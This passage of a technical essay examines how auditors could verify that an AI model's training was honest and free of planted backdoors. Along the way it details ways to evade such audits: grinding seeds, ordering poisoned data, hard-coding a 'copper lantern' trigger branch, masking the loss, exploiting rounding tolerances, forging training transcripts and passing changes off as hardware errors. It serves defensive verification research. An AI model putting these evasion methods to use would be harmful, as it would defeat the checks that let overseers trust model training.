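The proof assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The first problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the second is to find a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions.

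In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm works on lattices with a special algebraic structure, which cryptographers use because it makes encryption more efficient. The number of steps grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$ for a structure of size $n$. With $n = 1{,}024$ and base-2 logarithms, this is $2^{100}$, compared with $2^{30}$ for the polynomial $n^3$ and $2^{1024}$ for the exponential $2^n$.

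The backdoor proof relies on lattices without this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on cryptography based on such lattices, and that its other findings strengthened the theory behind this cryptography. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's four papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The assumption behind the backdoor is therefore now slightly better supported.

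Even the attack on structured lattices is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that breaking the smallest versions of current standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the researchers behind the backdoor, told NPR that the attack was very theoretical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

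OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, has also led to new attacks that run on ordinary computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, these attacks are slightly faster than exponential and work only on structured lattices, so they do not contradict the assumption either.

In April 2024, a researcher announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, a close relative of the problem that protects the backdoor. This would have been more serious, but the researcher gave up the claim after two colleagues found a bug (Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*). Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services has since claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier work had connected to several lattice problems. The Quantum Insider's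 *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* treats this as early work that needs validation. If Simon's result is correct, it could remove the basis for the proof. Auditors still wouldn't automatically have a usable test, because the algorithm would need a large quantum computer.

### Data order and corrupted generators

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the order of clean images, and that one pass through the data in a hostile order can undo what a model has learned. These attacks depend on choosing each batch to suit the current weights, which a developer cannot do if the seed fixes the whole order in advance.

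The generator that turns the seed into further random numbers needs as much care as the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the precedent of Dual EC DRBG, a generator standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its output looked random, but anyone who had chosen its constants in a certain way could predict later output from earlier output. A corrupted generator in a training program could turn even an honestly drawn seed into pancake vectors. The training specification should therefore name a standard public generator without unexplained constants, and the developer should commit to it before anyone knows the seed.

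### Who should supply the seed

Goldwasser and colleagues briefly name three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the developer proves that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers generates them together.

If the verifier supplies the randomness for the initial weights and the data order, a short seed is enough. This method is simple, but everyone else has to trust the verifier. A corrupt verifier could help the developer search for a useful seed and then send that one, and nobody could tell afterwards.

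A developer can prove that its initial weights follow from a certain seed, but no proof about the seed's value can show that it was random, because an honest generator of four-digit numbers is as likely to produce 0000 as 7302. The proof is useful only if the developer could not choose the seed. Choi and colleagues limited the choice by computing the seed from a hash of the training data, but a developer could still get a new seed whenever it liked by adding a comma to one document.

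Several parties can generate the randomness together to avoid relying on any one of them. Suppose three organisations each pick a random string of bits and publish a commitment to it. Once all three commitments are public, they reveal the strings, say 1101, 0110 and 0011. They then combine these into a string that has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the three have a 1, which gives 1000. If at least one organisation picked its string at random and kept it secret until the others had committed, the combined string is random too.

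This works only if everyone reveals their string. The last organisation can calculate the result before revealing its own, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault and force a restart. If one seed in ten has a property it wants, one restart raises its chance of getting such a seed from 10% to 19%. The group therefore needs a way to finish without the missing string.

A public beacon publishes such random values at fixed times, then signs and archives them so that anyone can check years later which value appeared when. NIST has operated a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Another beacon, drand, is run jointly by several organisations, so that a large enough group of them can produce the next value but a smaller group can't predict it. A developer could also hash the values of two beacons together, although the operator of whichever beacon publishes last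 might try many values before choosing one.

### From the beacon to the weights

The developer has to fix everything else before the beacon publishes. A run could start like this:

1. The developer publishes commitments $C_D$ to the data and $C_P$ to the program, and names a future beacon value, such as the first one after noon next Friday.
2. The beacon publishes that value, $R$.
3. Anyone can compute the training seed $s = H(R \,\|\, C_D \,\|\, C_P \,\|\, j)$, where $j$ is the number of the run.
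4. The named generator expands $s$ into the initial weights and the data order.
5. The developer publishes a Merkle root of the initial weights, and the auditor checks that they follow from $s$.

To expand the seed, the program can hash it together with a label and a position. For weight number 5,000, it might hash $s$, "weights" and 5,000, and turn the result into two numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. A standard formula converts these to a normally distributed value:

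$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u}\,\cos(2\pi v)$$

With $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.1$, this gives about 0.95. If the specification calls for weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the weight is 0.019. For the data order, the program can hash $s$, "order" and each document's number together, then sort the documents by their hashes. The different labels keep the program from using the same random numbers twice.

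The auditor needs to check all the initial weights, because a backdoor may occupy only a few of them. A hand-built signature checker with a million weights would make up about 0.00025% of a 405-billion-weight model. To have a 99% chance of sampling at least one of those million weights, the auditor would have to check about 1.9 million weights at random, and many more if the checker were smaller.

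If the architecture is public, anyone can easily check every weight by generating the weights and comparing the root. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is manageable for a research group. A developer that wants to hide the architecture would need a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measure the work in constraints, the elementary equations a proof has to check, and expect a cluster of 1,024 chips to handle about a billion per second. If generating a weight takes 800 constraints, the proof would take nearly four days, and the developer would have to do it only once per run.

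### Searching for a useful seed

Grinding means trying many seeds and keeping one that has a wanted property. If each seed has the property with probability $p$, then in $N$ independent attempts

$$\Pr[\text{at least one success}] = 1 - (1-p)^N \le Np$$

For the Fourier backdoor, this probability is negligible. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, and a key works if it brings $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ within 0.05 of a half-integer for each of them. If the vectors are drawn honestly, the probability that a given key does this is at most about 0.1 for one feature and about $10^{-10{,}000}$ for all 10,000. The attacker may look for a key after seeing the vectors, so the bound has to cover every possible key. If a key is 10,000 bits long, there are about $10^{3{,}010}$ keys, and the chance that any of them works is at most about $10^{-6{,}990}$. Trying $10^{30}$ seeds would raise this to $10^{-6{,}960}$.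 An attacker who could build this trapdoor by choosing the vectors therefore has no realistic chance of finding one by searching for a seed.

Searching for a helpful data order is much easier. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakens a backdoor, so an attacker might want as many poisoned documents as possible near the end of the run. If the corpus contains 250 of them, a random shuffle puts about 25 in the last tenth. Roughly one seed in 500 puts at least 40 there, and the best of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would put about 59 there. The attacker can find these seeds by calculating each shuffle, without training anything. The advantage is modest, and it disappears if the attacker gets only one seed from a beacon after committing to the corpus.

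A beacon gives less protection against common properties. Suppose one run in ten happens to produce a model that favours its developer's products when a customer is undecided. The developer trains ten models from ten beacon values and releases one with this trait. The bound $Np$ equals 1, so it rules nothing out, and the exact probability of getting at least one such model is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The developer carried out every run honestly but still deliberately caused the behaviour by choosing which model to release.

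If the trait is already visible after 5% of training, the developer can stop unsuitable runs early and avoid the high expense of ten complete pretraining runs. On average, it would abandon nine runs before finding a suitable one, and the total compute would equal about 1.45 full runs.

An auditor can allow for this only if they know $N$, so developers need to declare every run they start. Each run has to count from the commitment, before the beacon publishes. If it counted only from the first training step, a developer could learn the seed, test it on a small model and drop the run without declaring it if they disliked the result.

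The seed rule makes much of this enforceable. A developer can train unregistered models, but it can't release one with a valid proof, because the proof has to use a seed derived from an earlier public commitment. Each usable seed requires a separate commitment, and the auditor can count the commitments. A developer could get around this by registering runs under other companies' names, so the register also has to identify who controls each company.

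Developers sometimes restart training for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure or instability. After a crash, the developer should continue from the last saved weights with the same seed. If it has to change the program and start again, the register should show both runs and the reason for the change. Developers that plan to train several models could commit in advance to a rule for choosing between them, such as picking the one with the lowest loss on an agreed set of texts. If the unwanted trait is independent of that loss, the chance that the chosen model has it stays at 10% however many models the developer trains.

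### Seeds and initial weights in the blueprint

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues meets only part of these requirements. The private training specification contains one seed for shuffling and a master seed for the other random choices. The developer has to register every part of the program that uses randomness and derive that part's random numbers from the master seed in a fixed way, with a separate label for each use. The developer therefore can't switch to a more convenient seed during the run, but still chooses both seeds.

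In a variant for developers that can't store the weights from every step, the design allows a public beacon to select which steps the auditor checks before the developer deletes the old weights. The same kind of service could also supply the training seed with little extra work.

The security theorem doesn't cover the origin of the initial weights. The genesis proof doesn't close this gap, because a developer can correctly perform one training step from weights that contain a backdoor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind an upgrade for this, called V8, but it still needs exact definitions of the initialization methods and the normal distribution sampler, a fixed storage format, and rules for converting between number formats. These details matter because changing one bit of one weight changes the Merkle root.

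A beacon would also require a change to the order of the commitments. In the current design, the developer commits to everything in a single hash, so it knows both the seeds and the initial weights while it can still edit the data. Splitting the commitment in two would fix this:

$$h_1 = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(D)\big), \qquad h_2 = H\big(h_1 \,\|\, R \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(\theta_0)\big)$$

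The specification in $h_1$ would name a future beacon value instead of containing seeds, and the developer would publish $h_2$ after the beacon had produced $R$. The proof would then also have to show that $\theta_0$ is the output of the declared generator for the seed derived from $R$ and the earlier commitments. A developer whose initial weights contained pancake vectors or a hand-built signature checker would fail this check.

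## Proving that every gradient step was honest

Once a developer has fixed the data, the program, the seed and the initial weights, and the program specifies the arithmetic down to the last bit, only one set of final weights is correct. A dishonest developer can still produce different weights by departing from the program at any step. To rule this out, an auditor needs an exact definition of a correct step and a way to check that every step met it.

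### The relation for one step

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 3 and a target of 5, its output is 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next weight is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Anyone who has these numbers can check each calculation, and a developer who wanted the next weight to be 2.5 would have to do one of those calculations incorrectly.

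A pretraining step has the same parts. With AdamW, a common optimizer whose update Akgül and colleagues write out in full, step $t$ is correct if

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_t &= \mathrm{Batch}(D, r, t) \\
g_t &= \nabla L(\theta_{t-1}; B_t) \\
m_t &= \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \\
v_t &= \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 \\
\theta_t &= \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda \theta_{t-1} \right)
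\end{aligned}
$$

The first line selects the batch determined by the seed. The second covers the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and the loss, and the backward pass, which works back through the layers to get the gradient. The optimizer's state consists of $m_t$ and $v_t$, running averages of the gradient and its square. The last line updates the weights. The hats mark a correction that matters only early in training, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and the $\lambda$ term shrinks every weight slightly.

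The proof has to cover the optimizer's state because a developer who can edit it can change the weights without editing them directly. Suppose a model is trained with Adam, with $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and one weight has gradients close to zero and a running average of squared gradients $v = 0.0001$. If the developer secretly sets that weight's momentum $m$ to 0.5, the next step moves the weight by 0.0003 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 0.0135. The forged value shrinks by only a tenth at each step, so the weight eventually moves by about 0.135. If the model's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, that change is nearly seven times as large.

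To link the steps, the developer publishes a commitment $C_t$ to the weights and the optimizer's state after every step. The proof for step $t$ shows that the step turns the values committed to in $C_{t-1}$ into those committed to in $C_t$. The next proof starts from the same $C_t$, so the developer can't swap the weights between steps. If all $T$ proofs hold and $C_0$ commits to the initial weights that follow from the seed, then $C_T$ commits to the correct final weights.

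The layers within a step are linked in the same way, since the committed output of one layer must be the input of the next. Because the commitments fix both ends of every link, the developer can prove the links in any order. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to combine calculations from many layers and training steps into one proof.

### Correct steps of a malicious program

These equations leave it to the program to define the loss and the layers of the model. Suppose the program contains a function $\tau$ that copies each batch, inserts the phrase "copper lantern" into the copy and adds a recommendation for the company's products. The program then trains on

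$$L'(\theta; B) = L(\theta; B) + c\,L(\theta; \tau(B))$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the second term. The model learns the backdoor although no document in the corpus contains it. Every step is a correct step of this program, so a complete proof would be valid.

Changing the loss can also bias the model towards the company, without any inserted text. Liang and colleagues write the usual training loss with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count. Ordinary pretraining counts nearly all tokens, while fine-tuning typically ignores the user's question and counts only the answer. A program could set the mask to zero for every unfavourable review of the company's products. An auditor would find these reviews in the corpus, and the batches would include them, but the model would never learn to predict them.

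An attacker can also build a backdoor into the architecture. A developer could add a small branch with fixed weights that activates only on the tokens of "copper lantern", and connect it to the output. Training wouldn't remove this backdoor, because gradient steps never change the fixed weights. Anyone who retrained the model from scratch on clean data with the same architecture would get the backdoor again.

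The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has no operation for editing text, so its checker would reject the function $\tau$. The branch is harder to exclude because a developer can build a detector from ordinary matrix multiplications and activation functions. The blueprint's specification lists update operations separately for each layer, so a developer might be able to declare a layer that never updates and choose its initial weights by hand. If the initial weights had to come from a public seed, a frozen layer would contain only random numbers.

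The specification describes mathematical operations, and the checker compares the chips' results with it. The auditor therefore doesn't have to inspect the developer's training code or compilers. If an insider tampers with a compiler so that it changes the gradients, the results no longer match the specification. The auditor also doesn't have to inspect the software that would translate training code into a specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a bug there could make an honest developer's proof fail but couldn't make a dishonest developer's proof pass.

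### A specification the auditor can't read

Somebody still has to read the specification, but in the blueprint the auditor sees only its hash. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by having the developer and auditor agree beforehand on the network, optimizer, learning rates and number of steps. A frontier developer would be reluctant to share these details because its competitors would like to know them too.

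One compromise is to let a few auditors read the specification under a confidentiality agreement and publicly approve its hash. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditors' judgement and honesty. Another is to prove facts about the specification without revealing it. The blueprint already includes plans for claims of this kind, such as that a run includes no reinforcement learning. A developer could similarly prove that every layer follows a public template, that the optimizer updates all the weights, and that the loss counts every token. Layer sizes and learning rates could stay secret.

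A template works only for a conventional design. If a developer has invented a new type of layer, that layer is probably its most valuable secret, and it's also the part an auditor most needs to read.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Proof systems usually calculate exactly, with whole numbers modulo a large prime, whereas training chips round, so their results depend on the order of additions. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect even in a trivial calculation, summing the squares of a matrix's 10,000 entries, all equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but Nvidia's A100 chip gave about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave about 0.99999905.

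Converting the model to whole numbers changes the calculation slightly. At a scale of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 731. Liang and colleagues do this for their outcome certificate, where a slightly different score does little harm. In a training run, the differences feed into every later step, so a proof about the whole-number run doesn't apply to the weights that the chips produced. The developer could train in whole numbers from the start, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that no frontier model is currently pretrained entirely this way.

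Exact arithmetic has a big advantage for checking. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The auditor can pick a random vector $z$ and test whether

$$A(Bz) = Cz$$

This test, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. It checks every entry of $C$ at once, and a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most one divided by the prime.

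Rounding makes the test fail for honest developers. Suppose the matrices are single numbers and the chip rounds to two significant digits. If $A = 1.4$ and $B = 1.7$, the chip computes $C = 2.4$. For $z = 3$, the right side is $2.4 \times 3 = 7.2$. On the left, $1.7 \times 3 = 5.1$ and $1.4 \times 5.1 = 7.14$, which rounds to 7.1, so the two sides differ even though the chip multiplied and rounded correctly.

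### What a tolerance lets through

The obvious fix is to accept small differences. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how much freedom this gives an attacker. In their system, a provider runs a model for a customer, and anyone can rerun it and dispute the result. The result stands if every operation is within a set tolerance. They tested attackers who altered intermediate values as far as the tolerance allowed to try to change the model's answer.

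Three ways of setting the tolerance were compared. The worst-case bound assumes every rounding error goes in the same direction, so for a sum of $n$ numbers it grows in proportion to $n$. The probabilistic bound assumes the errors are independent and grows as about $4\sqrt{n}$, which makes it about 25 times tighter than the worst-case bound for 10,000 numbers. The third tolerance comes from measuring how much results differ between four types of chip. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the target was among the answers closest to the model's original choice.

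| Tolerance | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Measured differences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured tolerance stopped every attack even after Yao and colleagues tripled it. This is good evidence that it works for checking a single answer, but training gives an attacker many more chances. Suppose a checker accepts an error of one millionth in each weight at each step. Over 100,000 steps, a developer who always pushes a weight in the same direction can move it by 0.1, five times the standard deviation of 0.02 in the earlier example. Honest rounding errors of that size would mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.0003. A checker that looks at one step at a time wouldn't detect the developer's drift, though later gradients might push the weight back.

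Möller and colleagues found that tiny differences can also decide what a finished model does. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one chip and a different label on another. They first moved the model's decision boundary very close to the picture, then tried reordering the weights or flipping five bits until the two chips produced different labels. The attack worked in at least 94% of cases for nearly every pair of chips, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

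The reordering makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so a proof in whole numbers can't reveal its effect. A bit-exact proof of training would stop a developer from making these edits during the run, but it would not guarantee that the model behaves identically on every chip customers use.

### Checking the chips' own arithmetic

The blueprint allows no tolerance. It requires training to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same bits, and proves statements about the rounded numbers themselves.

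When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention. The measurements don't cover tensor parallelism, where several chips share one matrix multiplication and add up their results. For large messages, the only deterministic settings they found cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64% or 89%. They propose writing special software for this case.

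*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for a developer and an auditor to get matching results on different types of chip. Both calculate with extra digits and then round, which usually gives the same number. When a result is almost halfway between two rounded values, the developer logs which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. This removes the need for a tolerance, but a dishonest developer could still choose the rounding direction in close cases.

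To prove a rounded calculation, the blueprint splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, all whole numbers. In BF16, a format many developers use for training, 6.5 is 208/128 × 2² and 0.75 is 192/128 × 2⁻¹. The checker multiplies 208 by 192 and adds the exponents 2 and −1 to get 4.875. It then adds this to the running total and checks that the chip rounded the total correctly. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. Activation functions are simpler because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the checker can look up each answer in a table.

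Each type of chip adds numbers in its own order and rounds them in its own way, so each type needs a separate set of constraints. Somebody also has to test that those constraints match the real chip.

Freivalds' algorithm doesn't work on rounded numbers, so the checker has to recompute entries one by one. Recomputing all of them would take something like 100,000 times as much work as planned in the blueprint, so the auditor recomputes only a sample. A proof in native arithmetic therefore covers only part of the calculation the chips carried out. A proof in whole numbers can cover every entry, but it is a proof about a different calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that new methods that tolerate a bounded error will eventually cover every entry of the calculation the chips actually performed. The bound would have to be tight, for the reasons that Yao and colleagues' attacks illustrate.

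### How much a spot check misses

The blueprint samples twice: the auditor picks some of the steps, then some of the entries in the results of each step. If we leave out the cryptographic errors and assume that the auditor looks at every layer of a chosen step, the bound becomes

$$\Pr[\text{escape}] \le (1-a)^k + k\,n\,(1-b)^q$$

Here $a$ is the share of steps that the developer altered and $k$ is the number of steps the auditor checks. Each step has $n$ results to check, $b$ is the share of wrong entries in an altered result, and $q$ is the number of entries checked per result. The first term is the chance that the auditor chooses no altered step. The second term covers the case where the auditor chooses an altered step but sees only correct entries. The second term can exceed 1 when $b$ is small, so it's more informative to consider the sampling of steps and the sampling of entries separately.

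| What the developer altered | What the auditor checks | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 99% |
| 4 of 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 96% |
| 250 of 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 8% |
| 1,000 of 100,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.004% |
| 1% of the entries in one result | 4,605 entries | About $10^{-20}$ |
| 0.1% of the entries in one result | 4,605 entries | 1% |
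| 0.01% of the entries in one result | 4,605 entries | 63% |

The lower half of the table applies only if the auditor has already chosen the altered step. If a developer alters 0.01% of the entries in one result at one step, the overall chance of detection is 1% of 37%, or about 1 in 270. The largest matrices inside the layers of Llama 3.1 405B have about 872 million entries, so the developer could alter about 87,000 of them at those odds. Each entry in the output of attention takes much more work to recompute, so the blueprint checks only 500 of them. Even if the step is audited, a change to 0.1% of that output's entries goes undetected 61% of the time.

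The row for four steps matters because Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor in a partly trained model with the equivalent of about four fully poisoned batches. A developer could log the declared batches, compute the gradients on four poisoned ones instead, and go undetected 96% of the time. To have a 99% chance of catching a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 99,000 of the 100,000 steps.

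An auditor can sample more effectively by always including the last steps of the run, which would catch a developer that overwrites the weights at the end. The developer could overwrite them before those steps instead, but its backdoor would then have to survive some clean training. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoor only slowly, so the auditor might have to check many final steps.

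Sparse checks are much better suited to the blueprint's original purpose of limiting computing power than to excluding backdoors. Four extra steps add 0.004% to the computation of a 100,000-step run, which is too little to matter to a regulator. A violation large enough to matter leaves many traces. If a developer secretly uses a wider model, the committed matrices have the wrong shape, and opening one weight can reveal it. If the developer runs extra steps, the devices on the network count more rounds of communication than were declared. A backdoor requires no minimum amount of extra computation and needn't change the shape of any matrix.

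### Keeping the audit seed secret

The probabilities in the table assume that the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will check. A developer that knew the audit seed could make all its changes in unchecked steps and never be caught. The auditor in the blueprint therefore reveals the seed only after the developer's record is final. Because the auditor committed to the seed earlier, it can't change the seed before revealing it, for example to avoid a step that a corrupt colleague knows is bad.

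The audit seed must be separate from the training seed, because the developer needs the training seed during the run. After the reveal, a public function derives the steps, layers and entries from the audit seed, with a different label for each. An employee of the auditor could still leak the seed. A public beacon that publishes its value after the record is final would remove this risk.

The rules also have to cover a developer that says it has lost the data for a chosen step. Under the blueprint, a missing step counts as a failed audit. If the auditor drew a new sample instead, a developer with 250 bad steps could use this excuse whenever the first sample included one of them, which would raise its chance of escaping detection from 8% to about 15%.

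Requiring the developer to keep the weights from every step is demanding because of the storage involved. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would fill 81 petabytes. The developer can instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, provided it also saves the optimizer's state and everything else that affects the result. The developer could also divide the run into windows, each with its own audit seed. The auditor reveals the seed when a window closes, and the developer deletes the old weights only after proving the steps it selects.

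### Checking every step

A universal proof covers every training step, so the developer can't hide a dishonest one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues build such a proof recursively. After the first step, the developer proves that the step was correct. After each later step, it proves that the new step was correct and that it has a valid proof for the steps before it. Each proof therefore covers the whole run so far, and the auditor needs to check only the last one, whose size doesn't grow with the number of steps.

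Their system covers every step in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar upgrade for the blueprint, but point out that it would remove only the sampling of steps. Unless the proof for each step also covered every entry, a developer that altered 0.01% of the entries in one result at one step would still escape detection 63% of the time. The chance of escaping would fall to about 1% if the developer did this at ten steps, so the upgrade would at least force an attacker to make few changes.

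Very small changes could still go undetected. If the developer altered one entry in a matrix of 872 million, a check of 4,605 entries would find it about once in 190,000 tries. A developer that made one such change at every step of a 100,000-step run would have a 59% chance of escaping detection. Excluding these changes requires a proof that covers every entry at every step.

### Silent hardware errors

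Chips sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours in large data centres. They estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes around 10 million chip-hours, so an honest run would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors.

These errors make a bit-exact audit difficult to pass. Suppose errors affect 100 of 100,000 steps. An auditor who checks 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of choosing at least one affected step, and if errors affect 1,000 steps, it's nearly certain. When the developer reruns an affected step, the chips will probably give the correct result this time. One different bit changes the Merkle root, so the rerun won't match the record and an honest developer will appear to have cheated.

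If the auditor excuses occasional mismatches, a dishonest developer can blame deliberate changes on the hardware. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into image classifiers by flipping a single bit. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. A single flip can change a weight substantially if the bit is in the exponent. In BF16, for example, it can turn a weight of about 0.02 into about 0.32.

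Li and colleagues attacked finished models and carefully chose which bit to flip. Nobody has shown that one flipped bit during pretraining can plant a backdoor in a large language model, and later training might well undo the effect. But if auditors expect hundreds of errors in an honest run, a dishonest developer could pass off that many deliberate changes as errors.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for statistical differences between real errors and deliberate changes, but leave the design of such tests as an open problem. Real errors should be random or linked to known causes, such as a faulty memory chip or overheating, whereas deliberate changes may form a pattern. A test would need many events to find a pattern, and a developer that made only a few changes could attribute them to a chip with a history of faults.

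Excusing no errors would be safer. The developer would have to go back to the last correct weights after every error and repeat all the steps since then. A universal proof would enforce this, because no valid proof exists for a corrupted step. The amount of repeated work depends on how quickly the developer notices each error. If finding each one takes 100 steps, 100 errors would add about 10% to a run of 100,000 steps, and 1,000 errors would double its length.

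## Forged training records and swapped weights

A developer could hide how it trained a model by forging the record of the training run. Auditors work from a training transcript, which contains the run's checkpoints, batches, settings and seeds. A spoofed transcript passes their check but doesn't describe how the developer made the weights. For example, a company could train a model on poisoned text, then invent a run on a clean corpus that supposedly produced the same weights. If the auditors accept this transcript, they will learn nothing about the model by examining the clean corpus.

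### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Researchers first studied such records as a way to settle disputes about ownership. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to help a company show that it had trained a model that somebody else had stolen. During training, the company saves the weights every $k$ steps and notes which data it used in between. In a dispute, a verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and gets $W'_{t+k}$. The verifier accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the next saved weights:

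$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ must be large enough to allow for rounding differences between machines, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass over the data, because a forger would probably need a few big jumps to reach the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing a plausible log from the finished weights would take at least as much work as training, but they couldn't prove this for every method of forgery.

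Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could forge training logs with less computation than honest training takes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only with settings that the verifier should control. They then demonstrated forgeries that took less computation and didn't have this limitation.

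One weakness was the tolerance, because the verifier accepts any gap between checkpoints that are close enough together, whatever happened in between. Fang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance between two separately trained models, so 125 gaps can span that distance. Their forged logs passed even when the verifier checked every update. Another weakness was the rule for choosing which updates to check. A forger who knows that the verifier repeats the five largest updates in each pass can compute those five honestly and invent the rest.

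Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn, and they suggested commitments as a promising direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a forgery-resistant version as unsolved. In *PoLO* (2025), the developer embeds a chain of watermarks in the model during training, and forging a record takes 1.1 to 4 times as many resources as producing an honest one. That might deter a thief trying to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding a backdoor may be willing to pay for two training runs.

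Statistics about a training run cannot replace repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,700 runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Gradient measurements exposed heavy tampering, such as reversing the sign of many gradient entries. But none of the statistical detectors in the study could distinguish genuine runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine measurements. Only recomputing randomly chosen segments exposed these fabrications. The verifier also needed their own training run for comparison. With that run included, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to retrain the model, which is more than any auditor could supply for frontier pretraining.

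### Proving which transcript is the original

For planted behaviour, the forger is usually the developer, who knows the true training record and may have more computing power than the original run required. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines a stricter goal for this case, proof of training transcript. A transcript consists of the settings $\mathbb{M}$, the ordered data $\mathbb{D}$ and the saved weights $\mathbb{W}$. The verifier should nearly always accept the original transcript, and constructing another acceptable transcript with substantially different data or settings should be infeasible within a stated amount of computation.

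The meaning of "substantially" matters for backdoors. Shavit measures differences in data by the number of examples someone would have to insert or delete. If a scheme ignores differences of up to 1,000 documents, a developer could omit from its transcript the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, and the transcript would still count as accurate.

Shavit knew of no provably secure scheme but suggested several defences. If the starting weights must be generated from a short seed, a developer can't report one long run as several shorter ones, each starting where the previous one ended. The developer can also commit to its data and settings before training. Auditors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer would then submit a transcript without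 knowing which tests it must pass.

Choi and colleagues turned these ideas into practical tests. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A seed determines the starting weights and data order, which rules out many fabrications. An auditor can retrain the segment between two consecutive checkpoints and compare the result with the record. Retraining one segment means repeating one eighteenth of the run, so the auditor uses tests that need less compute to decide which segments to retrain.

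Those tests use the drop in loss that follows training on a text. For a text $d$ and weights $W$, the researchers define memorization as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - L(d; W)$$

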